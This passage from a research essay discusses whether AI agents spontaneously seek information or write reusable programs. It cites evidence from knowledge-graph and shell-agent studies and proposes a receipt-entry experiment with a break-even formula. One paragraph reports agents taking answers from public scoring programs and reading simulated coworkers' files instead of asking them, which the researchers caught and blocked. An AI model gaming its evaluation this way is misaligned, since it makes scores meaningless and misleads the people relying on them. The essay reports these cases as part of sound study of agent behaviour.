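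*Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) provides some evidence on when writing programs helps. Its agent answers questions about a large network of linked records, which it can search as files and process with its own Python programs. The study compared it with two agents that had ready-made tools for exploring the network, one of which could also write code. On 100 questions where both of those agents looked up linked records at least ten times, the first agent ranked the right answer first more often, by 9.0 and 6.0 percentage points. On the other 610 questions, its lead was only 1.3 and 0.2 points. Programs helped most where the work was repetitive, as the break-even condition predicts. This result doesn't show whether the agent wrote more programs when it expected more repetition.

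The same agent searched first and programmed later. Python made up 8.2 per cent of its actions in the second fifth of a typical task and 83.3 per cent in the last fifth. Its programs often used record numbers from earlier searches, so it couldn't write those programs until it had searched. The order of steps within a task doesn't show which tendency appeared first in training, because a model that had learned both at the same time would still look at the data before processing it.

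Agents have also sought information that nobody asked them to find. While developing the tests for *Is Bash All You Need?*, the researchers caught agents with a shell taking answers from the scoring programs, which were in a public repository. Other agents read the files of simulated coworkers instead of asking them. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the reported runs. These cases attracted attention because they spoiled the scores, whereas an unrequested tool that did no harm might go unnoticed, so they don't show that unprompted information seeking is more common than unprompted toolmaking.

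### A test for spontaneous toolmaking

The convergence thesis predicts that an agent will make reusable tools without being told to, and more often when it has more future uses for them. No published study appears to have tested this directly. None of the experiments above varied the number of future uses while leaving the agent free to ignore tools.

Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Suppose an agent has to enter the totals from scanned receipts, which arrive one at a time, and the instructions ask it to use as few steps as possible without mentioning tools. Each receipt takes 6 steps by hand. Writing a program takes 20 steps, and there is an 80 per cent chance that it works, in which case each receipt takes 1 step. If the agent knows at the start that n receipts will come, the expected number of steps saved by writing the program is

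0.8 × 5n − 20 = 4n − 20

With 3 receipts, the program wastes 8 steps on average, and with 30 it saves 100. As with the unfamiliar switch in the earlier game, an agent that weighs future use will write the program for 30 receipts but not for 3. If the agent never writes the program, the experimenter should tell it to do so in a separate run to find out whether it can.

A model trained on human text might pass this test by imitation, since people tend to write programs for long, repetitive jobs. The experimenter could check this by telling the agent that the computer will delete all saved files after each receipt, including the agent's record of its own code. The agent would then have to rewrite the program every time, losing an average of 16 steps per receipt. A model that only associates thirty receipts with writing a program would still write one, but a model that weighs future use would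 work by hand. The program also has to be hard enough to write, because an agent that could produce it in a single step, as the office agents apparently often could, would have little reason to keep it.

To find out whether information seeking comes first, researchers would have to run both this test and a test of information seeking, such as the one with the switch, on versions of an agent saved during training. They could then see which behaviour first came to depend on the number of future uses. Baker and colleagues ran their transfer tasks on versions saved at each phase of hide-and-seek, but those tasks measure skills such as counting and construction, not how often an agent investigates when it doesn't have to.

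Tests of a language model would start with the version from just before reinforcement learning. If that version already looked things up, and made tools when it had enough uses for them, it would have learned both from human text. Testing later versions could then show how reinforcement learning changed the two tendencies, but not which one it would have produced first. Testing an agent that learned from scratch, in a world where it could make tools and not just move them, would answer that question more clearly.
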